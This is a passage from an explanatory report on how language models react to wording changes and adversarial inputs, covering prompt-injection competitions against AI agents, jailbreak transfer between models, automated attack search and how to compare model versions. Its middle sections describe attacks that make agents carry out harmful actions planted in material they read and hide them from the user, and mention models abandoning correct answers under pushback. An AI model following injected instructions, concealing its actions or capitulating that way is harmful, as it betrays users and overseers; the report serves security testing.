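Part of this link is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each version, independently of the others, it will be right on all 24 about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). At 80% accuracy, that falls to 0.5%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used the same calculation as a baseline. For the film reviews, this baseline is 33% to 54%, well below the consistency they measured.

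But the baseline is easy to beat, because it assumes that every review is equally hard and that a model's answers to different versions are independent. In practice, some reviews are much clearer than others, and a model will get those right every time. A model that misjudged the same three reviews in all 24 versions would have an accuracy of 97% and a consistency of 100%. Beating the baseline therefore shows that examples differ in difficulty, but not that mastering a task makes a model less sensitive to wording.

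The 92.4% also doesn't show whether the more accurate of two models is the more consistent on a given task, which is what most readers choosing between them want to know. It mainly shows that models are more consistent on easy tasks, because most of the variation is between datasets. Average accuracy ran from 45% on the hardest dataset to 97% on the easiest, while the nine models were within two points of each other on the film reviews.

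The evidence on that point is mixed. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differed by one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. But the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on only 56%, a gap too large to be explained by chance, even with 100 questions. On MMLU, a 6-point difference in accuracy accompanied a 40-point difference in consistency.

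Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models, but they reanalysed an older benchmark, ToRR, that had included several from 2024. On ToRR's questions about Wikipedia tables, the more accurate models were generally more robust. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% with a robustness of 80%, and Mixtral 8x7B scored 62% with a robustness of 29%. On the questions about financial reports, though, the most robust of the 14 models was Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 4%. It ranked first because it was nearly always wrong, and the measure counts consistently wrong answers as robust.

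### Elementary questions and the newest models

The models in these studies are no longer the best available. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them released in the second half of 2026, on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of the 136 question families has an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the picture. Some variants have a different correct answer from the original, so they are not strictly perturbations.

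Each model had six tries at every question. The strict score for a question is the probability that four tries drawn from those six are all correct. A model that was right five times out of six scores only 1/3, because 5 of the 15 possible draws leave out the wrong answer. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the probability of 16 correct answers in a row. The last column of the table shows what that probability would be if errors were random and independent.

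| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

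The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. Much of that drop is also arithmetic. If these models had missed the same 3% of questions on every try, and those questions were scattered at random over the families, about 88% of families would have had no errors. The actual 86% is close to that, which suggests that the best models mostly fail on the same questions repeatedly. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model never got right in six tries, and half to questions that it got right only some of the time.

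These results fit the mastery argument better than the gpt-oss results do. Consistency rose with accuracy across the 18 models, and models with equal accuracy, such as Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra, had similar consistency. But even the best model failed to give 16 correct answers on about one family in 13, so "mastered" has to mean well above 95% accuracy if users are to stop worrying about how they write a question.

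Two features of the test make the newest models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary text. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had failed, so the set consists of difficult cases. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The top nine models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% on families with pictures.

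When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on text-based maths and symbol tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision tasks fell by only 3 points. A recent model run at low effort to save money may therefore be less consistent than the same model at high effort.

Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Different models tended to fail on the same question, so what looks like sensitivity to small changes may partly be a difference in difficulty. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which suggests that it was harder than the other three, even though reviewers had judged the four equivalent.

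### Answers that flip while the average stays still

A change to the prompt can make some answers wrong and others right, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues measured this by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, using each of ten passages twice, and compared how often the model was right.

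Zhang and colleagues reported three numbers for each model. These were the average change, in which gains and losses cancel out, the average absolute change, which ignores direction, and the average loss among the tenth of questions with the largest losses. Random variation alone would make the last two larger than zero, so they estimated its size from the clean runs and subtracted it. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, with reasoning switched off.

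| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Average absolute change | Loss on the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 appears perfectly robust on average, but its chance of answering correctly fell by almost 20 percentage points on the worst-hit tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 lost more than twice as much on its worst-hit questions. The gpt-oss models show the same pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users can infer most of a model's robustness from its accuracy.

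Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that no setting had more than a tiny effect on average accuracy, and concluded that the changes act as arbitrary noise. A tiny average effect is what one would expect if the changes were flipping many answers in both directions.

Few real prompts begin with pages of nonsense, but ten tokens of made-up words were enough to cause some instability, and so were random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions in the same conversation. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its loss on the worst-hit tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Even a low reasoning setting removed most of GPT-5.4's gap with GPT-5.5, although some questions were still badly affected at the highest setting.

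Training that makes a model more useful can make this problem worse. Zhang and colleagues compared two small open-weight models before and after the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant. Google's gemma-4-12B gained 20 points of accuracy on the older MMLU benchmark, but its loss on the worst-hit tenth also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. A more accurate model has more accuracy to lose, which may explain some of that increase. It can't explain much of the increase for Qwen3.5-9B, whose accuracy rose by about one point while its loss on the worst-hit tenth rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points.

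Which questions flipped in one model did not predict which flipped in another. On MMLU-Pro, the question-by-question correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. Measurement noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same method found an average correlation of 0.37 between GPT-5.4's changes under different kinds of irrelevant text. A model's sensitivity to particular questions thus partly carries over from one kind of distraction to another, but not to other models. Kelly and colleagues saw more overlap between models, probably because their variants changed the question itself and some variants were harder.

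### Which of the five claims hold

Every study here found that accidental changes had some effect on every model tested, including the most recent. The claim that such an effect exists is about as well supported as a claim of this kind can be.

Only some changes affect all models in the same direction. In *Brittlebench*, typos lowered average accuracy for all eight models, by 4.3 to 9.3 points. Omitting small words and putting quotation marks around the prompt also lowered it for all eight. Padding with spaces slightly raised accuracy for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 but lowered it for most of the others. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of both Llama 3.1 models, perhaps because GPT-4o's rewording made the questions clearer.

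Romanou and colleagues checked whether their results held for three small models from other families (Mistral, Phi and Gemma) on three of the benchmarks. Word-level changes and padding lowered the accuracy of all three. Added text lowered Mistral's accuracy by 4.8 points, hardly changed Phi's and slightly raised Gemma's. It is therefore fair to expect typos, but not paraphrases, to lower an untested model's accuracy.

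The size of the effect transfers much less well. On the three benchmarks used for the check, the original eight models' word-level losses ranged from 5.0 to 12.2 points. They look more similar in the table above partly because each figure there is an average over six benchmarks. Applying the formula from the previous section to the three-benchmark losses gives a 95% prediction interval of 2.2 to 12.9 points for a new model. The three new models lost 2.8, 5.5 and 6.0 points, all within the interval, though Mistral's loss of 2.8 was smaller than any of the original eight. For padding, the interval runs from −3.4 to 21.1 points, which is too wide to be much use. Both intervals are probably too narrow, since six of the eight models come from two families.

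Small changes to a prompt can change how models rank. In *Brittlebench*, a single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, where a case is one change on one benchmark. That figure leaves out Claude and GPT-5, and it counts any change of order, including swaps between neighbours with nearly equal scores. Rank correlations are more informative because they measure how much the order changed. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave averages of about 0.9, so the order hardly changed. Quotation marks and blank lines changed it much more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. With quotation marks, for instance, Qwen3 8B fell from three points ahead of Qwen3 4B to more than six points behind.

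Robustness rankings can also depend on the measure used. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, changed the politeness, punctuation, spacing and length of prompts for 11 models and compared the answers with those to the original prompts. Among the three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers changed least when measured by shared wording, and GPT-5.4's changed least when measured by similarity of meaning. Shared wording is the weaker measure because it penalises harmless rephrasing. Newer and larger models were not consistently more stable. The ranking also varied between datasets, though some of those reversals may be due to chance because each dataset had only 16 prompts.

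There is least evidence that models fail for the same reason. The clearest case is in code, where Romanou and colleagues applied word-level changes to HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Qwen3 32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. Both models copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs no longer ran, though their logic was often intact. On school maths problems, the same two models' results differed widely. Padding lowered Qwen's score by 44.6 points and Llama's by 4.5, while added text lowered Qwen's by 11.3 points and raised Llama's by 11.8.

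Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for a common cause of prompt sensitivity inside 50 open-weight models. They split each model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, such as "lay" and "eggs" together, and compared these contributions under two almost identical prompt templates. The contributions changed less in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also changed less when the prompt included worked examples, and in dense models, where the whole network processes every token. All four factors worked mainly by stabilising combinations of few words.

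This gives some support to a shared mechanism, but it conflicts with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that later training can make models less stable. The two studies measured different things. Qin and colleagues found that most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same, so their measure can detect large changes that no user would notice.

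## What tests show for adversarial inputs

In the test described in the previous section, nonsense text changed different answers in different models, with no overlap beyond chance. Adversarial inputs transfer much more. An attack that works on one model often works on others, but how often depends heavily on which model the attack was developed on.

### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. Each cell gives the share of successful attacks on the source that also work on the target. In this invented example, a tester runs the same 100 attacks on models X, Y and Z. Ten work on X, 40 on Y and 80 on Z. Eight work on both X and Y, nine on both X and Z, and 36 on both Y and Z.

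| Source | Works on X | Works on Y | Works on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (10 attacks) | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Y (40 attacks) | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| Z (80 attacks) | 11% | 45% | 100% |

X is the most robust model. Most attacks that work on X also work on Y and Z, but few of the attacks that work on Y or Z work on X. The difference in how many attacks work on each model is enough to explain this asymmetry, so it isn't evidence that the attacks on X are unusually powerful. Eight attacks work on both X and Y, which is 80% of the ten that work on X but only 20% of the 40 that work on Y.

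It is more informative to divide each cell by the target's overall success rate. Attacks that work on X have an 80% success rate on Y, twice the 40% for all attacks. Attacks that work on Y have a 20% success rate on X, which is also twice the overall figure of 10%. When every attack runs on every model, this ratio is always the same in both directions, because it equals

N × n_XY / (n_X × n_Y)

where N is the number of attacks, n_X and n_Y are the numbers that work on each model, and n_XY is the number that work on both. A ratio of 1 means that success on one model is no guide to success on the other. For X and Z the ratio is only about 1.1, so the 90% in the top right corner mostly reflects how easy Z is to attack.

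The diagonal is 100% here only because the tester did not rerun the successful attacks.

### The 2026 prompt-injection competition

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, so that the agent follows them instead of doing what the user wants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to find such attacks, run by the security company Gray Swan. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

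The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low rate per attempt can still leave a persistent attacker many ways to succeed. Excluding a four-scenario pilot, participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues then took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and reran them on all 13 models and two others. The table shows some rows of their transfer matrix.

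| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | (source) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Qwen3 VL was the most vulnerable model in the reruns, where 53% of all attacks worked on it, although attacks had succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, describes the same one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

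Unlike the tester in the invented example, participants searched for attacks on each model separately, so counting alone wouldn't make the matrix asymmetric. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Results from Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, support this explanation. Only 16% of all the attacks worked on it, compared with at least 44% of those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition.

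Another possible reason is that the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 came from the minority of scenarios in which anyone had broken it, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenarios would help separate the two explanations.

### How far the competition's numbers can be trusted

Participants could try an idea on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have made attacks look more transferable than if people had worked on each model separately. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The successful attacks also included groups of nearly identical texts. The largest group, 63 attacks from one person, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. There were therefore fewer independent attacks than successful ones.

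Participants also put uneven effort into attacking the models, though this probably doesn't explain the differences between them. Participants saw the models under random names, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often on models that more people attacked. The co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which each had a model in the competition.

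The row for Claude Opus 4.5 contains only 44 attacks. If 44% of them worked on some target, the 95% interval would run from about 29% to 59%, and it would be wider if many of the attacks were related. Each attack was also tried only once on each model. Many failed when rerun on the model they came from, although at least half of those from the Claude and GPT models worked again. A transfer rate of 50% may therefore be about as high as the rate at which the same attacks work again on their source model.

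Reasoning was off for all 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without, so reasoning may make models slightly harder to attack. The organisers also asked developers to turn off the separate filters that many products use, and they let attackers see the whole conversation. The success rates are therefore not estimates of how often attacks on real products succeed.

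### The 2025 competition and TRAP

Gray Swan had run a larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and that more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Participants broke every model on every type of target behaviour. Comparing this success rate with the later competition's 3.2% is of little use because the models, scenarios and definition of success were different.

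The 2025 transfer matrix shows the same asymmetry and also suggests that related models share weaknesses. Attacks transferred especially well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. A range this wide would be expected if the rate depends on both the source and the target.

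In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 630 attacks on six models, each working as an agent on copies of popular websites. They counted an attack as successful if the agent went to the attacker's site. The success rate was 13% on GPT-5 and 43% on DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

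Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better when the source model is more robust. But every attack ran on every model, so much of this pattern is arithmetic: fewer attacks succeed on a robust model, so the same number of shared successes is a larger percentage of its total. Eighty attacks worked on GPT-5, 273 on DeepSeek-R1 and 71 on both. Those 71 are 88.8% of GPT-5's successes but only 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's. Even if all 80 had worked on DeepSeek-R1, the second figure could not have been higher than 29.3%.

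If success on one model had been unrelated to success on the other, about 35 attacks would have worked on both, half the actual number. An attack that works on either model is therefore about twice as likely as an average attack to work on the other.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean a model is robust. Only 17% of attacks on Llama 4 Maverick worked, but it completed just 22% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5. Some attacks may have failed because the agent never got far enough to carry them out. An agent with a more capable model could have the same weakness and a much higher attack success rate.

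### Attacks that a computer generates

Attacks that software has optimised against one model sometimes transfer much less well than the human-written attacks in the two competitions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the white-box search described earlier, on Qwen3-4B. Attacks optimised for single tasks succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop may come from the change of model family. It may also come from using a small model as the source, since competition results suggest that attacks from weak sources rarely work on robust targets. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

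Other machine-generated attacks do transfer between model families. In *Heads of Security* (2026), language models learned to attack the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. One of them produced 100 attacks, of which 91% worked on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a model from another developer, and 75% worked on GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model in the source's own family. Asking for more reasoning lowered the transfer rate on some targets but raised it on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

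Transfer rates also depend on what counts as success. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) searched for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models and reran them on the other generations. The attacks led to harmful answers 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were found on, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others, so attacks don't always transfer well within a model family. When any non-refusal counted as success, the transfer rate into Gemma 1 was about 50%. An earlier version of the paper had reported these higher non-refusal figures as the transfer rate. A reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing harmful, so a study that counts non-refusals may greatly overstate how well attacks transfer.

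### Capability is a weak guide

Some evidence suggests that models handle typos and similar changes more consistently as they get better at a task. The competitions give less reason to expect a similar trend for attacks. Among the 13 models in the 2026 competition, the correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

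With only 13 models, though, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data don't rule out a fairly strong link. Individual models provide better evidence against relying on capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2.

Within a family, the more capable model was sometimes more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. But in tests with attacks from the 2025 competition, GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack, and attacks succeeded at quite different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar capability. More reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini. Dziemian and colleagues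 think a developer's training methods matter more than capability. These results fit that view, but neither competition varied the training to test it.

### Do similar models fail on the same attacks?

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) proposes that attacks transfer when two models represent text in similar ways. A representation is the list of numbers a model computes internally for a piece of text. If two models place the same prompts close together, an attack that exploits a flaw in one model's representations may exploit the same flaw in the other's.

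The study compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 10,000 ordinary prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in that model's representations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33. The prompts were harmless, so the measure doesn't directly depend on what a model refuses.

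Angell and colleagues then ran each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on every model. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it was with the harmful request. A jailbreak's strength on the source model was its average score there, and it succeeded on the target model if at least one answer scored 0.5 or more. The researchers measured how well strength on the source predicted success on the target using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

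An attack's strength on the source model was a good predictor of transfer for every pair of very similar models. For dissimilar pairs, it ranged from a poor predictor to a good one. The relationship was tighter for models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity is therefore a reason to expect attacks to transfer, though they may also transfer between dissimilar models.

The paper counts 380 pairs, but it averages the two directions of transfer, so there are only 190 different results, all from the same 20 models. Because of this averaging, similarity can't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. Attack strength might explain it, because an attack that works on a robust model may be stronger than one that works only on a weak model, and would then work on more targets.

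A correlation could also arise if similar models had similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues tried changing the similarity. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, attacks on the trained model then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but imitation changes more than a model's representations, and similarity and transfer didn't rise in step during training. Measuring similarity requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it to predict transfer between most commercial models.

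### Choosing attacks for a test

Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark built from the 276 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, but people who searched for new attacks broke the model in 13 scenarios. Passing a test built from attacks on weaker or older models is therefore poor evidence that a robust model is secure. *Heads of Security* likewise notes that the low transfer in its own results doesn't rule out attacks adapted to the target.

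An attack that succeeds on the most robust model available is a good reason to test other models soon. It may well fail on them, since some targets resisted more than half of the 44 attacks from Claude Opus 4.5, but few other old attacks are as likely to reveal a problem.

An average over all sources can hide this. Only 1.6% of the attacks in the rerun set came from Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova 1 Premier together supplied about a quarter. A benchmark with that mix mostly measures resistance to attacks that worked on weaker models. Reporting the success rate for each source alongside the target's overall rate makes the result much easier to interpret.

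Fixed sets of attacks also stop being informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported in July that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests. But other current models can still be easy to break. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions that same month. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

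Newer competitions have continued to find large differences between models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported on a prompt-injection competition with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. For a separate round later that month, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists attack success rates per attempt for 24 models, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates don't measure transfer, so they don't show whether attacks still transfer mainly from robust models to weaker ones.

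A tester with a limited budget who runs old attacks alongside a search for new ones should start with those that worked on the most robust models, take them from as many scenarios as possible, and run each one several times.

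## Testing successive versions of the same model

The most reliable way to find out whether a finding survived an update is to run the old and new versions side by side.

### Running both versions together

The tester gives both snapshots the same questions, with and without the perturbation, in the same weeks and with the same settings, and compares how much the perturbation lowers each snapshot's score. Comparing only the scores on misspelled questions would be misleading, because a more accurate successor can score higher on them even if typos lower its score just as much.

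Suppose an old snapshot answers 80% of 2,000 questions correctly without typos and 74% with them, while its successor answers 88% and 84%. The loss has fallen from 6 points to 4. If typos turn 9% of the old snapshot's answers wrong and 3% right, and 6% and 2% of the new one's, the standard error of the change in loss is

√((0.12 − 0.06² + 0.08 − 0.04²) / 2,000), or about 1 point

The 95% interval for the improvement therefore runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. With 1,000 questions it would run from −0.7 to 4.7, and the tester couldn't say whether the update had helped. This formula assumes the two snapshots fail on unrelated questions. If they tend to fail on the same ones, the true standard error is smaller, and calculating it from the question-by-question differences is better.

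The scale matters here too. In log-odds, the two losses are 0.34 and 0.33, so on that scale the update changed almost nothing.

Each snapshot also needs at least two runs, to show how much its results vary without an update. If the old snapshot loses 6 points on Monday and 4.8 on Thursday, a loss of 4 points on its successor is much weaker evidence of improvement. One snapshot's variation can't be assumed for the other, because models differ widely in how consistent they are. When Sarkar had eight models repeat a task, the average overlap between a model's own answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 means identical.

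Alternating between the snapshots within the same days is best, so that any change in the provider's servers affects both. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) distinguishes rerunning a finding under its original configuration, rebuilding that configuration with the model and the day held fixed, and checking whether the finding persists in other versions. The original finding, about models' beliefs while playing games, recurred on new games under the old configuration. But the format of the replies differed between the two periods, even under the same configuration.

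A side-by-side test also needs exact snapshot names. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) warns that OpenAI silently updates the models behind names ending in "latest", so a tester who uses such a name may end up comparing a model with itself.

A sensible first step in checking a published result is to reproduce it on the original model. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeats an earlier study with the same prompt, data and method before trying other model families. If the result doesn't reappear on the original model, the update can't explain its absence on the new one. The old snapshot should also go first if its retirement date is close. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) completed all its runs on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshot before the snapshot's deprecation date. Meeting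 such a deadline takes planning, since two of the paper's research questions alone required more than 3,000 requests.

### Why a published number is a poor baseline

Testing only the new model and comparing its result with one from an old paper takes half as many runs as testing both, but the tester can't tell whether a difference comes from the model, the settings, the grading or the analysis.

Test settings alone can change a score as much as a new model generation would. In the typo experiments by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 42% of 100 school maths problems when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned step by step. A newer model that scored 85% would look much better than GPT-4o if compared with the first figure, but worse if compared with the second.

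Reusing the old grader doesn't solve this, because its error rate can differ between models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured how often models abandon a right answer when the user pushes back. A grader that looked for the right answer in the reply missed many of these cases because models often mention the right answer while abandoning it. It underestimated the rate by 18 points for a Qwen model and by 24 for a Llama model.

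A grader can also go out of date when the facts it relies on change. When models write code, they sometimes include instructions to install a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can then register malware under that name. Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models from 2023 and 2024 were invented, as were 21.7% of those mentioned by open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and at first graded them with the old study's lists of real packages. But those lists lacked packages registered since then, and the grading also counted some correct import statements as inventions. Checking every name against the live registries lowered each model's rate by about a fifth, to between 3.6% and 5.0%. With the old lists, the worst of the new models would have looked less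 reliable than the earlier commercial average.

The corrected figures are more accurate but not strictly comparable with the old ones, which may still contain the same kinds of error. This complicates Churilov's most surprising result, that all five models invented more packages in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The gap of 2.3 to 3.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But Churilov didn't run any of the original models under the new grading, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal comes from the models rather than the change in grading.

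The choice of analysis can also change the conclusion. Długosz and colleagues first found significant changes in 10 of the 20 models they retested, but in only 8 after recalculating significance from the same answers with a more reliable method.

Researchers can make later comparisons easier by publishing the details needed to re-run a test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists the exact prompt template, the settings for generating text, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining results. Researchers should also publish the raw answers.

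### Successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of versions. It began in 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026. It tested snapshots of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three generations of Llama and four of Qwen, running each task three times.

The study tested each version for misclassification, jailbreaks and hallucination. The misclassification tests altered the instructions or questions in tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Other, mostly older models had produced these alterations, so every version was tested on the same ones. The jailbreak tests used three automated methods that adapt to the target, in effect running a new search on each version. In the hallucination tests, the model had to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one.

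Updates did not consistently improve robustness. The clearest case is the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, which resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it but did worse on misclassification and on most of the hallucination test. The table shows its accuracy on film reviews with original and altered instructions.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Original | Altered | Loss in points | Loss relative to original |
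|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 31.8 | 36% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 15.1 | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 31.2 | 42% |

The November snapshot lost the most relative to its starting accuracy and the least in percentage points. Neither figure means much, because guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. A score of 18.9% implies that most replies didn't contain a usable answer, and Liu and colleagues found that this snapshot often ignored the required format. The update therefore made the model worse at following the format, which users would notice, but probably didn't damage its understanding of film reviews.

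Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety measures made the November snapshot worse at other tasks. That is possible, but OpenAI has not published enough about the training for anyone to check, and three snapshots are too few to establish a trade-off.

Later models gave mixed results too. The newest GPT-4 snapshot, from April 2024, scored 68.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while the three earlier snapshots scored 84% to 87%. It also lost more accuracy when the instructions were altered. The newest GPT-4o snapshot resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors in most comparisons but handled altered instructions no better. The smallest third-generation Llama chat model resisted two of the jailbreak methods better than its second-generation counterpart and one method worse.

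Liu and colleagues also repeated the misclassification test every week from late January 2024, using the undated names for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's results shifted sharply between 12 and 19 February, with accuracy falling on three of the five tasks and rising on one. OpenAI had pointed the undated GPT-3.5 name to a new snapshot on 16 February. GPT-4's results barely changed throughout. In a weekly test like this, the weeks without an update show how much the scores ordinarily vary.

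### Scores across generations of open models

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's published score also applies to its successors. It tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. Each benchmark had 200 questions and three prompt templates, which makes 180 evaluations (12 models × 5 benchmarks × 3 templates).

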